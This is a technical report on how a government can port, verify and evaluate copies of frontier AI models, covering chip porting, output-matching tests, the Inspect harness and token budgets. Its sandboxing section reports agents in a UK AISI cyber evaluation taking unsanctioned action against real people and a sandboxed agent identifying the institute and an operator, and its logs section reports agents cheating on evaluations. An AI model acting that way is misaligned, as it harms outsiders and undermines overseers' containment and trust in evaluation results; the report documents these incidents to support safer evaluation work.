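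On 26 August Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. The workaround had been hiding a bug in the XLA compiler for TPUs. The bug affected approximate top-k, a fast operation that finds the most probable tokens and should make mistakes only among the least probable of them. For some batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on which operations ran before or after, or on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on CPUs.

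Anthropic confirmed the fault on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It also reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September after matching complaints, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it never reproduced the fault on that model. It then switched to exact top-k and moved some more operations to 32-bit precision, accepting a small loss of efficiency. The corrected version can still differ slightly in which tokens it keeps near the threshold, so Anthropic warns that a few users may need to adjust their top-p setting.

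Anthropic's pre-release benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial on a small group of servers missed all of these faults. Anthropic says this was partly because its evaluations were too noisy, and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so scores barely changed. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which the faults occurred, and the symptoms varied by platform. Anthropic has since built evaluations that separate working from broken versions more reliably, and has promised to run quality checks continuously on its live servers.

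The postmortem is unusually detailed for a company's account of its own mistakes, but it does not give the effect of the faults on any benchmark score. The faults would probably matter more in long agent tasks than in single questions. If a fault affected 0.8% of requests at random, 55% of runs with 100 requests would contain at least one bad answer, though the agent might recover from it.

For a government, it matters that the improbable tokens and the top-k fault occurred only on TPUs, even though the weights were the same on every platform. Anthropic had engineers who knew the model, access to Google's XLA team, and millions of users to report strange answers. A government team with its own port would have a few dozen users at most. However, a team that runs one model on one kind of chip has far fewer combinations of model and hardware to keep consistent. It should ask the developer which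 chips produced any reference outputs, since the developer's own versions for different chips may differ slightly.

### PyTorch and vLLM on TPUs

vLLM's history on TPUs gives some idea of how long it takes to bring an engine to a new chip. In February 2025 a small group of Google engineers and core vLLM contributors set out to support a few models within two months. They managed it, using PyTorch/XLA, and raised throughput by 3.6 times for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2.1 times for a 70-billion one along the way. By October 2025 the software was up to five times faster than the first prototype. So even specialists who knew both sides needed two months for a first version, on models far smaller than K3, and most of the speed came later.

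The October 2025 version translated PyTorch code into JAX with a tool called Torchax. It lacked efficient kernels for MLA and for very large mixture-of-experts models, the two features K3 or DeepSeek would need most. vLLM's *Recommended Model and Feature Matrices* still listed both as unfinished in June 2026.

TorchTPU is the third approach in less than two years. It makes a TPU appear to PyTorch as an ordinary device, so vLLM can reuse its existing model code. Google released it as open source in October 2026, and vLLM now has a plugin for it. Kernels written for the Torchax version carry over because the lowest layer is still specific to TPUs (SemiAnalysis, *TorchTPU*, 2026). SemiAnalysis used a test version of TorchTPU to serve Qwen3.5 in 8 bits on Google's seventh-generation TPUs. Qwen3.5 has 397 billion parameters, which makes it a seventh of K3's size.

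SGLang instead has a version written in JAX. LMSYS (2026) lists Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM among the model families this version supports, but does not specify K3. It also announced a PyTorch-based version for later in 2026.

Help Net Security notes that Google's promise of "minimal code changes" has yet to be proven in practice. The same caution applies to Amazon's TorchNeuron, released the same week. Amazon had not published any speed comparison with rival chips at launch, according to Clubic's *Avec TorchNeuron, Amazon ouvre une brèche dans la forteresse logicielle de NVIDIA*. *Pluggable PyTorch LLM Inference Architecture with vLLM and AWS Neuron Backends* (Biran, 2026) describes a plugin that lets vLLM use Trainium as well.

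Both tools move PyTorch models off Nvidia's chips. A government is more likely to need to run a model written for TPUs on GPUs, and these new tools do little to help with that.

### Developers that have ported closed models

Google has solved this reverse problem for Gemini. In April 2025, *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) announced that Gemini would run on Google Distributed Cloud, a system for customers' own buildings, with a public preview from the third quarter. The servers use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, and Nvidia worked with Google on the project.

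The service has since become generally available, including a version for sites with no outside connection. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* names three Singapore government bodies among the early users: the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies, GovTech Singapore and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency. *What's new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in October* (Barrett and Bartoletti, 2026) reports that the isolated version also supports Nvidia's eight-chip B300 servers.

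This is the best public evidence that a frontier model trained on TPUs can run on GPUs in a government's own building. It is a limited precedent because Google wrote both the model and much of the TPU software, and had Nvidia's help. Google does not seem to have published how long the port took or how closely the GPU version matches the TPU one.

Customers also don't get the weights in a usable form. The system relies on Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which keeps data encrypted while the chips process it. The Paypers' *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses* explains that this protects the customer's prompts from outsiders and the model from unauthorised access. An agency could send classified questions to such a copy but could not inspect or change the model.

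Anthropic's Claude, the other example, is sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Converge Digest's *Anthropic secures 5 GW of AI compute in expanded $100B AWS deal* lists Nvidia GPUs as the chips for Microsoft's cloud. Anthropic therefore already has a version of Claude for Nvidia GPUs, the chips a government is most likely to own.

### What a government can choose

| Choice | Advantage | Drawback |
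|---|---|---|
| Rent the developer's kind of chip | The developer's code runs unchanged | The chips are usually in a cloud company's building |
| Have the developer port the model | Its engineers know the model and can compare both versions | The developer sets the pace, and may deliver a sealed system |
| Port it with the government's own team | Full control over the code | Slow specialist work, with the greatest risk of unnoticed faults |

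Before choosing, the government should ask whether the developer already runs the model on Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic and Google probably do this for Claude and Gemini, and OpenAI and xAI almost certainly do for their models. If so, no port is necessary, and the government can request the GPU version of the engine and the developer's tests for it.

A model that the developer has not yet released, the kind a safety institute most wants to see early, may not have a GPU version. A developer that trains on TPUs or Trainium has little reason to finish one before it needs it for customers. The quickest option is then to rent the kind of chip the developer uses. Anyone can rent Trainium from Amazon and TPUs from Google, and Oracle plans to offer TPUs in its cloud in 2027, according to Barrett and Bartoletti. Security requirements determine whether the weights can go on these clouds, and may rule it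 out for classified work.

A port by the government's own team looks like the last resort for a closed model. Amazon says that moving code to new chips used to take months of rewriting and checking. Amazon sells a product that shortens this work, but its estimate fits vLLM's experience with TPUs. If the team must port the model, it should still try to rent a few chips of the type the developer uses and run the original on them, or at least a tiny version with random weights. Otherwise it can check its port only against whatever values the developer recorded.

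## Checking that the copy behaves like the developer's model

A copy of a model can write fluent text and still be set up wrongly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer loaded the public weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2 into vLLM and replayed 4,000 requests that Moonshot uses to check companies hosting its models. Many of these requests should lead to a tool call, which is an instruction for the surrounding software to run a program such as a search. The model made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's own service but only 218 on vLLM. The vLLM copy had loaded normally and finished all but three of the requests, usually with ordinary text.

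The engineer traced most of the gap to how vLLM handled the chat template. Kimi's template adds the control tokens that open the assistant's turn only if the engine passes a certain argument. For security, vLLM passes only arguments that the template function names explicitly. Kimi's function accepted this argument without naming it, so vLLM left it out. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model continued the conversation instead of replying. vLLM also turned empty messages into lists, which the template printed literally into the prompt. Its parser expected identifiers like `functions.search:2` and discarded valid calls labelled `search:2`.

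After Moonshot corrected the template, valid calls rose to 1,007 according to the post's table, or 971 according to its text. 318 calls still failed, some because the model called tools not offered in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which blocks any token that would name an unavailable tool. vLLM had no such component, so part of the remaining gap came from the difference in serving software and not from the copy. A closed model's service may well include similar corrections that are missing from the files a government receives.

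### Faults that fluent text can hide

| Fault | What goes wrong | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation beyond the developer's format | Slightly wrong probabilities at every token | Long answers more than short ones |
| Template error | The model gets a layout it never saw in training | Prompt tokens, tool calls |
| Wrong temperature or top-p | Answers vary too much or too little | Repeated benchmark runs |
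| Lost reasoning text | The model continues without its earlier reasoning | Tasks with several tool calls |
| Strict tool-call parser | The engine discards valid calls | Tool-call tests |
| Numerical differences | Usually changes in the last digits, occasionally a wrong token | Token-by-token comparison |

Lost reasoning is easy to miss because a single question and answer never triggers it. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations*, a guide for companies that host its open-weight gpt-oss models, explains that these models can call a tool in the middle of their reasoning. The harness must then send the model its earlier reasoning along with the tool's result. If the server strips out that reasoning, the model must continue without it. As with K3, the developer's own files can contain errors. On gpt-oss's Hugging Face page, a user's post titled *Errors in chat template compared to spec*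 points out differences between the released template and OpenAI's published specification.

Small errors add up over long answers, as they do over long agent tasks. A fault that gave each token a 1 in 100,000 chance of sending the answer off course would spoil about 0.5% of 500-token answers but 39% of 50,000-token answers, a length that reasoning models can reach on hard problems.

### How Moonshot and OpenAI check other hosts

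Moonshot published its tool-call test because Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across hosting companies and customers had no easy way to check, according to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025). The test sends the same prompts to a host and to Moonshot's own service, then compares how each response ended and what the tool calls contained. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* documents a version of the test for a general testing toolkit.

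Its main measure is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made) and recall (the share of the official service's calls that the host also made):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The repaired vLLM copy had a precision of 82.0% and a recall of 85.2%, for an F1 of 83.6%. Schema accuracy, the share of calls with valid contents, was 76% for the copy and 100% for Moonshot's service.

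Even a perfect copy would not reach an F1 of 100%, because the model samples tokens at random and its choices sometimes differ between runs. Moonshot's standard and Turbo services made 1,286 and 1,301 calls on the same prompts. A fair test therefore has to measure how much the original varies from run to run. *KBF* (2026), a method for auditing resellers of AI models, treats two services as the same if the difference between them stays within the reference service's own variation.

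With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot released a broader set of checks, which Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes:

| Check | What it is meant to catch | Score of Moonshot's service |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | Servers that ignore the required temperature or top-p | Must pass before the rest |
| OCRBench, reading text in images | Broken image input, in about five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro, questions about images | Faults in preparing images | 78.8 |
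| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | KV cache bugs and quantisation loss in long answers | 98.4, the average of 32 runs |
| Tool calls | Missing, unnecessary or invalid calls | Published separately |
| SWE-Bench, repairing software | Faults in complete agent runs | Not given |

The whole set took about 15 hours on two servers, each with eight H20 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A team that can run the model at all therefore has enough compute for checks of this kind.

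Moonshot attributes a large share of the odd scores its users reported to wrong sampling settings. It now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service when the model reasons. It also found widespread differences, not explained by settings, between its service and outside hosts. Its post does not include the hosts' names or the size of the differences. Moonshot sells a service that competes with those hosts, so independent evidence is more useful.

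In August 2026, *Ventor-QTest* (2026) audited seven routes to one model, using a measure of how far apart two sets of outputs are, where zero means no difference. The official service compared with itself scored −0.0007, which is within the error of zero. All six third-party routes differed significantly from the official service, with Ark scoring 0.16 and Aliyun 0.57. The audit used only 12 fixed prompts, and a difference does not mean that a host's answers are worse. Still, none of the six commercial hosts matched the official service, so a government team should not expect its first copy to match the original.

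According to OpenAI's guide, a host should produce no invalid requests in the tool-call test and score over 90% on both pass@k and pass^k. These are usually defined as the share of tasks the model solves in at least one of k attempts and in all k attempts, respectively. OpenAI calls this a smoke test and also recommends running benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem on AIME and 8 on GPQA. If the scores are similar to OpenAI's, the guide considers the implementation "likely" correct. It gives no results for individual hosts.

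### How CAISI checked DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

CAISI runs Chinese open-weight models on servers it controls, not through the developers' services. It tested three DeepSeek models this way in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

In April 2026, CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud H200 and B200 GPUs. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings for context length, output length, temperature, top-p, system prompt and reasoning effort, and preserved the model's reasoning text. To rule out errors in its set-up, it then reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score. DeepSeek reports 90.1%, according to SemiAnalysis, and CAISI measured 90%.

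This check supported CAISI's main finding that V4 Pro was about eight months behind American models, whereas DeepSeek's own benchmarks put it roughly level with models two months old. The GPQA result made a faulty copy a less likely explanation for the difference. But GPQA needs no tools, and two of the benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, have the model work as an agent with tools. A fault like the one in vLLM's copy of Kimi K2 could lower the agent scores without affecting GPQA. CAISI does not report a separate test of tool calls, so its check does not rule out such a fault, though nothing suggests that one occurred.

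Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights in 16 bits and in 8 bits, so CAISI had to choose which version to test. According to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and served the 8-bit version on cloud H200s, B200s and B300s. It chose that version because Z.ai seemed to serve it to its own users, which CAISI inferred from a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. The model has 753 billion parameters, so the 8-bit weights take about 750 GB.

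CAISI then reproduced Z.ai's results on two benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, partly to confirm that the 8-bit format had not made the model perform worse. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, reports 91.2% on GPQA-Diamond and 99.2% on AIME 2026. CAISI measured 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond and did not publish its AIME figure.

For mathematics, CAISI had to use a prompt from Z.ai that asks the model for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without it, scores were 5 to 10% lower, a bigger difference than GLM-5.2's four-point lead over its predecessor on AIME 2026 in Z.ai's table. CAISI does not say whether the model reasoned worse without the prompt or the scoring program failed to recognise its answers. Z.ai put the prompt in a footnote to the model card, but a closed developer's equivalent may exist only in its internal evaluation code, so a government should ask for that code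 too.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before they had its weights, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released them. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and did not report reproducing Moonshot's scores. The assessment also gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, a test of writing software exploits, while CAISI's report two weeks earlier gave it 21.4%. Neither document explains the difference, which is about three times the earlier report's margin of error. Any comparison between a copy's score and a published score has to allow for such differences.

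### How many questions a benchmark check needs

A benchmark score is an estimate, and its standard error is the typical size of its random error. For a score p on n independent questions:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) ÷ n )

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so at a score of 90% the standard error is 2.1 points. CAISI's published margins of 2.0 and 2.1 points match one standard error. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so CAISI's score for GLM-5.2 is consistent with a true value from about 87.5% to 95.3%. The close match with Z.ai's 91.2% is therefore good evidence against a serious fault in the copy, but not against a mild one.

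To find how many questions would reveal a given drop, suppose the developer's score p₀ is known exactly and the faulty copy's true score is p₁. The team accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance (called the power) of detecting the fault:

n = [ 1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

With p₀ = 0.90 and p₁ = 0.88, the numerator is about 0.742 and the denominator is 0.0004, which gives about 1,850 questions. If the developer's score is also an estimate from a sample of the same size, both scores have sampling error, and each model needs about 3,800 questions.

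| True drop | Questions, developer's score known exactly | Questions per model, both sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 89% | 7,250 | 14,750 |
| 90% to 88% | 1,850 | 3,800 |
| 90% to 85% | 320 | 690 |
| 90% to 80% | 85 | 200 |

One pass through GPQA-Diamond can therefore reliably detect a drop of about six points or more.

These figures are calculated as if every answer were to a new question. That is too pessimistic when both models answer the same set, because then only the randomness of the answers matters. Suppose a model always gets 80% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and gets the remaining 15% right two times in three, for a score of 90%. If a fault lowers its success on those uncertain questions until the total is 88%, detecting the drop takes only about 1,400 answers from each model, or seven passes through the benchmark. OpenAI's eight attempts per question are close to that.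 The mix differs from model to model, but a team can measure it by running its own copy a few times.

A team needs fewer answers from a benchmark on which the model scores close to 100%, such as AIME. Detecting a fall from 99% to 97% against a known score takes about 290 answers, or roughly ten passes through 30 problems. However, a model with a mild fault might still solve easy problems, so the team should also include a harder benchmark.

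### An order of tests

Token-level comparison is a sensible first check because a single recorded answer gives thousands of numbers to compare, whereas a benchmark gives only one right-or-wrong result per question and does not show the cause of a fault.

The team compares prompts first. It runs a few hundred conversations, including some with tools and empty messages, through both the developer's formatting program and its own engine, and the token IDs must be identical. DeepSeek makes this easy for V4 by shipping Python scripts and test cases in place of a Jinja template.

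Next come the probabilities. The team takes answers that the developer's model wrote, feeds them to the copy, and records the probability that the copy gives to each token. Using a fixed text is important because if the copy wrote its own answer, one different token would change everything after it. If the developer also recorded its own probabilities, the average gap over N tokens is:

D = (1/N) Σ [ log p_developer(t) − log p_copy(t) ]

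D is zero for an exact copy and positive on average for a faulty one, because the tokens came from the developer's distribution. Two hundred answers of 2,000 tokens give 400,000 comparisons. A small gap at nearly every token would point to quantisation or a slightly wrong function. A few large gaps at certain positions or batch sizes would suggest a bug like the compiler fault that Anthropic found on TPUs.

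The team also has to know what gap is normal, as in LMSYS's check of its K3 training software. *API-TAIL* (2026), another auditing method, cites experiments in which changing only the inference software changed a model's outputs. By contrast, according to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai says it kept log-probabilities for GLM-5.3 in agreement to about 10⁻⁷, near the rounding limit of 32-bit numbers. A team with a different engine on different chips should expect larger gaps, so it should ask how far the developer's own versions differ from each other. If the developer also shares the sampling method and its seed, the number that fixes the random choices, the team can compare generated tokens directly. *DiFR* (2025) reports that a shared seed makes inference nearly deterministic.

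Once the token-level tests pass, the team should reproduce the developer's scores on at least one benchmark with short answers and one with long answers. It should use the developer's exact prompts, settings and scoring program, and run each benchmark enough times to detect the smallest drop in score it cares about.

Tool calls come last because they depend on everything checked before them. A test like Moonshot's covers invalid calls and calls the copy should have made but didn't. *AgentProv* (2026) adds a test that gives both versions several tools that do the same job, usually four to six, and compares how often each version picks each tool. The paper predicts that the test will still work if one version has an extra system prompt, since this changes the model's wording more than its choice of tool. That could help a government compare its copy with a commercial service.

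A short version of all these tests is worth repeating after every change to the engine, the drivers or the weight format.

### When the developer supplies no reference outputs

If the developer sells access to the model, the team can collect its own reference answers. It will usually get text but few or no probabilities, so it has to compare samples. One method is model equality testing, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025. It draws several answers to each prompt from both versions and computes:

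difference = average k(copy, copy) + average k(service, service) − 2 × average k(copy, service)

Here k measures how similar two answers are, for example by the share of positions where they have the same token. If the two versions have the same distribution, answers from different versions are on average as similar as answers from the same one, so the result is close to zero. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that with about ten answers per prompt, the method had a median power of 77.4% over a range of distortions, so it would miss a typical distortion about a quarter of the time.

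*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that needs fewer queries to the service. For each prompt, it ranks one answer from the suspect host among many, typically 100, from a trusted local copy. If the two match, the ranks are spread evenly. A government has the opposite problem, because it trusts the service and doubts its own copy, but the test should work just as well because it only checks whether the two match. For each prompt, the team could generate the 100 answers on its own machines and request just one from the developer's service.

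An accurate copy can still fail either test because the service may add hidden instructions, filter answers, fix tool calls or run a newer checkpoint than the one the government received. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) cautions that equality tests cover only the samples tested, so a faulty copy may also pass.

An unreleased model has no public service to compare against and often no published scores. Without either, the team can check only whether its own versions agree. It can compare the fast engine with slow reference code, the quantised weights with the full ones, and one kind of chip with another. These comparisons catch faults that the team introduced, but they can't reveal an error in the reference code or the documents, a missing prompt, a wrong recommended temperature, or a correction that the developer makes in its serving software. Neither these comparisons nor a checksum can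 show that the files hold the developer's strongest version of the model.

A developer could solve most of this by sending a small file of its model's activations. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that a provider record the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers for each request, so that a client can recompute any block and compare. A government could use the same kind of record from the developer to find which block of its copy goes wrong. For a model of K3's width, activations at ten boundaries for 100 prompts of 1,000 tokens would take about 14 GB at 16 bits. The developer would reveal little by sending them, since the government already has the weights that produce them.

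If the developer refuses, the team can still run experiments. A high score on a dangerous-capability test would be evidence of the capability, because faults in the copy seldom make a model more capable. But a low score might reflect the model's own limits or a fault in the copy, and the team would have no way to tell which.

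## Connecting the model to evaluation software

A copy that passes its checks can answer requests, but many experiments on dangerous capabilities need the model to issue a command, receive the result and generate the next command, often hundreds of times. Software called an evaluation harness manages this loop. UK AISI released its harness, Inspect, as open-source software in April 2024, and CAISI used it for the agent tasks in its assessment of GLM-5.2. A government team can therefore start from existing software, most of which works the same way for open-weight and closed models.

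### One turn of an agent task

Engines such as vLLM and SGLang offer a model through a web interface that follows the format of OpenAI's API. Inspect can use that interface directly, so the team mostly has to enter an address and a model name. One turn then goes like this:

1. Inspect sends the engine the conversation so far and a description of the tools the model may use.
2. The engine applies the chat template and generates a reply, and its parsers pick out the reasoning, the answer and any tool call.
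3. Inspect runs the tool in an isolated environment, for example by passing a command to it.
4. Inspect adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the engine.

The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. CAISI used ReAct (short for "reasoning and acting"), the basic agent that comes with Inspect.

If the tool-call parser misses a call, as vLLM's did with Kimi K2, Inspect receives ordinary text and has nothing to run. Harnesses often respond by prompting the model to continue. CAISI ran ExploitBench with a setting named AutoNudge, which presumably does this. These prompts help when a model stops too soon, but they can also hide a faulty parser, because each lost call then adds only one turn to the run. A team should therefore count the prompts in its first runs.

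### What each part of Inspect does

| Part | What it does | What a team with its own copy has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Combines a set of problems with a method and a grader | Which prompts and settings the developer used |
| Model connection | Sends requests to the engine, and retries them if they fail | How many requests to send at once |
| Agent | Runs the loop of replies and tool calls | Whether to keep the model's earlier reasoning |
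| Sandbox | Gives each attempt its own isolated machine | Where these machines run, and what they can reach |
| Grader | Scores the result | Whether grading needs a second model |
| Limits | Stop an attempt after a number of tokens, messages or minutes | Which limit is fair on slow hardware |
| Log | Records every message, tool call, setting and score | Who may read it, if the tasks are secret |

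A sandbox is usually a container (a lightweight isolated environment) or a full virtual machine. UK AISI published the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit for building sandboxes in August 2025. Weak isolation can lead to real harm. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. That October it described the changes it had made to secure its evaluations and the work that remained. In an earlier experiment, it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred one operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

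A government that holds a closed model's weights also has to protect them. Inspect passes commands into the sandbox and results out of it, so the sandbox needs no connection to the engine, and the team should make sure it has none.

In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find a hidden string, and the grader only checks whether the model's answer matches it. For software tasks, the grader runs tests on the model's code. For FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-level science questions, CAISI had a language model judge the short answers. On a network with no outside connection, the team would also have to host the judge model, on GPUs that the main model's sizing calculation doesn't include.

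*Logs.* UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a pass does not always mean that the model had the skill being tested. Someone has to check the logs, but a 200-turn attempt is too long to read in full for every task. UK AISI has released two tools to help with this. Inspect Scout analyses transcripts in bulk, and Transect helps an evaluator find the parts of an agent's work that need a closer look.

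*Retries.* An evaluation that runs for days will probably hit a crashed engine or a failed node. Inspect retries failed requests, and it can rerun the unfinished part of an evaluation while keeping completed attempts. An interrupted attempt normally restarts from the beginning, which may waste hours on a long task. The team also has to make sure the harness reruns crashed attempts, because scoring them as failures would make the model look weaker than it is.

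### Why agents load a cluster differently from chat

A chat user typically sends a short question and reads the answer. An agent sends its whole history again at every turn. Suppose that an attempt starts with a 2,000-token prompt, and that in each turn the model writes 1,000 tokens and receives 1,000 from a tool. The request at turn k then contains 2,000 × k tokens. After 100 turns, the model has written 100,000 tokens, and the harness has sent:

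2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens

Only about 2% of those are new. Without a prefix cache, the engine would process the other 98% again.

While a tool spends two minutes compiling a program, the GPUs can serve other sessions, but the waiting session's KV cache still takes up memory. If the engine discards the cache to make room, the session's next turn starts with a full prefill. At the rate Umans measured for a million-token prompt on two B200 nodes, reprocessing a 200,000-token history would take about half a minute.

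A harness should run more sessions than the engine can process at once, because sessions don't use the engine while they wait for tools. If tools take up half of each attempt, 32 sessions keep about 16 requests active, but all 32 need cache. For K3 with an average history of 100,000 tokens, the cache takes about 88 GB in total if the engine splits it across the eight cards. If every card keeps a full copy, it takes about 700 GB, nearly all the memory that the weights leave free on a B300 node.

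Time limits are also risky on a small cluster. A one-hour limit per attempt allows about 126,000 output tokens at 35 tokens per second, and twice as many on a service that is twice as fast. A token limit allows the same amount of output on the copy and on the developer's service.

### Token budgets

CAISI limits agents by weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

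Total input includes unique input, so an input token counts as a quarter of an output token the first time the harness sends it and as a fiftieth each time after that. These token weightings probably reflect the cost of processing each kind of token. CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens per task for its capture-the-flag set and for PortBench, in which the model rewrites programs in another language, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. ExploitBench had a limit of 300 messages instead.

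If only the prompt and the tool results count as unique input, the 100-turn attempt above comes to about 325,000 weighted tokens, of which 202,000 come from repeated reading. The total would reach 1 million after about 194 turns, when the model had written 194,000 tokens and the harness had sent 37.8 million.

UK AISI's limits look larger. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, each with five attempts of up to 2.5 million tokens. It also describes "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines where the model must complete 32 steps in order. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it, and gives the model ten attempts of 100 million tokens each.

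These limits probably count every token each time it is sent. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt cost UK AISI about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Those totals work out to 85 cents and about one cent per million tokens, which is plausible only if nearly all the tokens were repeated input billed at a steep discount. If so, 2.5 million tokens would last the example agent 49 turns, which is about 110,000 weighted tokens. UK AISI's limit for short tasks would then be much tighter than CAISI's, even though it is a larger number of tokens.

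UK AISI has found that raising the token budget changes how capable a model appears, and that fixed budgets can understate the capabilities of newer models in particular. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', and gives the token budget as one likely reason. The ranking of models may depend less on the budget. When UK AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens on its full set of 96 short tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

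### How long 285 tasks take on one node

CAISI's capture-the-flag set has 285 tasks. If every attempt uses its full budget of 1 million weighted tokens, and all of those are output, one B300 node at Umans' speed of 552 tokens per second needs:

285 × 1,000,000 ÷ 552 = 516,000 seconds, or about six days

Real agents use their budgets differently. In the 194-turn pattern, the 285 attempts produce only 55 million output tokens, which take 28 hours to generate, but the harness sends 10.8 billion input tokens. Umans' node processed about 4,500 prompt tokens per second while generating 552 output tokens per second, and the table uses both rates.

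| Assumption | One B300 node | Four B300 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole budget spent on output | 6 days | 1.5 days |
| 194-turn attempts, no reuse of earlier text | 28 days | 7 days |
| 194-turn attempts, 89.7% reuse, as Umans measured | 3 days | 17 hours |
| 194-turn attempts, all repeated text reused | 28 hours | 7 hours |

The prefix cache makes far more difference here than three extra nodes. The second row probably overstates the cache's effect, because a node generating few tokens could process prompts faster than 4,500 tokens per second. The other rows may be too optimistic, since Umans measured its speed with prompts of 8,192 tokens and these histories grow to 388,000. The table also leaves out the time that tools take. Some runs would be shorter, though, because a model that solves a task stops before its budget runs out, and GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the tasks.

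Adding nodes reduces the run time almost proportionally, because the tasks are independent and each node holds its own copy of the model. The gain ends when every task runs at once, which takes 18 nodes with 16 sessions each. After that, the run lasts as long as its longest attempt. At about 35 tokens per second, an attempt that wrote a million tokens would take about eight hours on any number of nodes.

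### Stopping early

Evaluators often give each task to the model several times because its answers vary. Some tasks give the same result every time, so further attempts add little. *Early Stopping*, a page of UK AISI's documentation for Inspect, describes a feature that lets a program skip tasks or repeats based on the results so far. AISI has also built optstop, a tool based on this idea, which it describes in *Optimal stopping*.

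During a run, optstop keeps a credible interval (a range that probably contains the true value) for the model's performance on each task and on the whole group of tasks. It calculates these intervals with a statistical model that combines the results while letting tasks differ in difficulty. It stops sampling when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the evaluation runs to its planned end. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop requires more data before stopping, because a single rare success may be what the evaluation is meant to detect. A cautious team can first apply it to a finished evaluation, or run it alongside a live one without letting it stop anything.

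UK AISI reports that optstop cut the number of planned attempts by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the tool, describes a design of 200 items with ten attempts each, in nine settings. The benchmarks UK AISI names (MATH, GPQA Diamond and WritingBench) consist of questions and writing tasks, not long agent runs. UK AISI also warns that the reduction may be smaller in designs with fewer attempts.

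CAISI's capture-the-flag test seems to be such a design. It reports a score of 39.3% for GLM-5.2 with a standard error of 2.9 points, which is what one attempt at each of 285 tasks would give:

√(0.393 × 0.607 ÷ 285) = 0.029

With one attempt per task there are no repeats to skip, so optstop could only leave out whole tasks. A team that accepted a standard error of four points would need about 150 randomly chosen tasks, which would shorten the run from six days to about three. With ten attempts per task, the worst case would be 60 days. Savings of 57% to 97% would cut that to between two and 26 days, but UK AISI has not shown that these savings carry over to agent tasks.

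CAISI has another way to save compute. Its overall capability scores use item response theory, a method from school testing, which gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Once CAISI knows from other models' results how difficult the tasks are, it can run a new model on some of them and estimate the model's score on the rest. It did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose 32% capture-the-flag score is an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

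### The joint test of Kimi K3

When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before its weights were public, the hosting setup limited them to a selection of cyber evaluations. They did not explain why. They published results for two evaluations, ExploitBench and "The Last Ones".

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 tasks | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
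| "The Last Ones", average step reached of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The institutes concluded that K3 was well behind the leading American models and ahead of GLM-5.2. The gaps are large enough that this order is probably right. K3's overall capability score is less certain because it is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on more tasks from several areas of cyber security.

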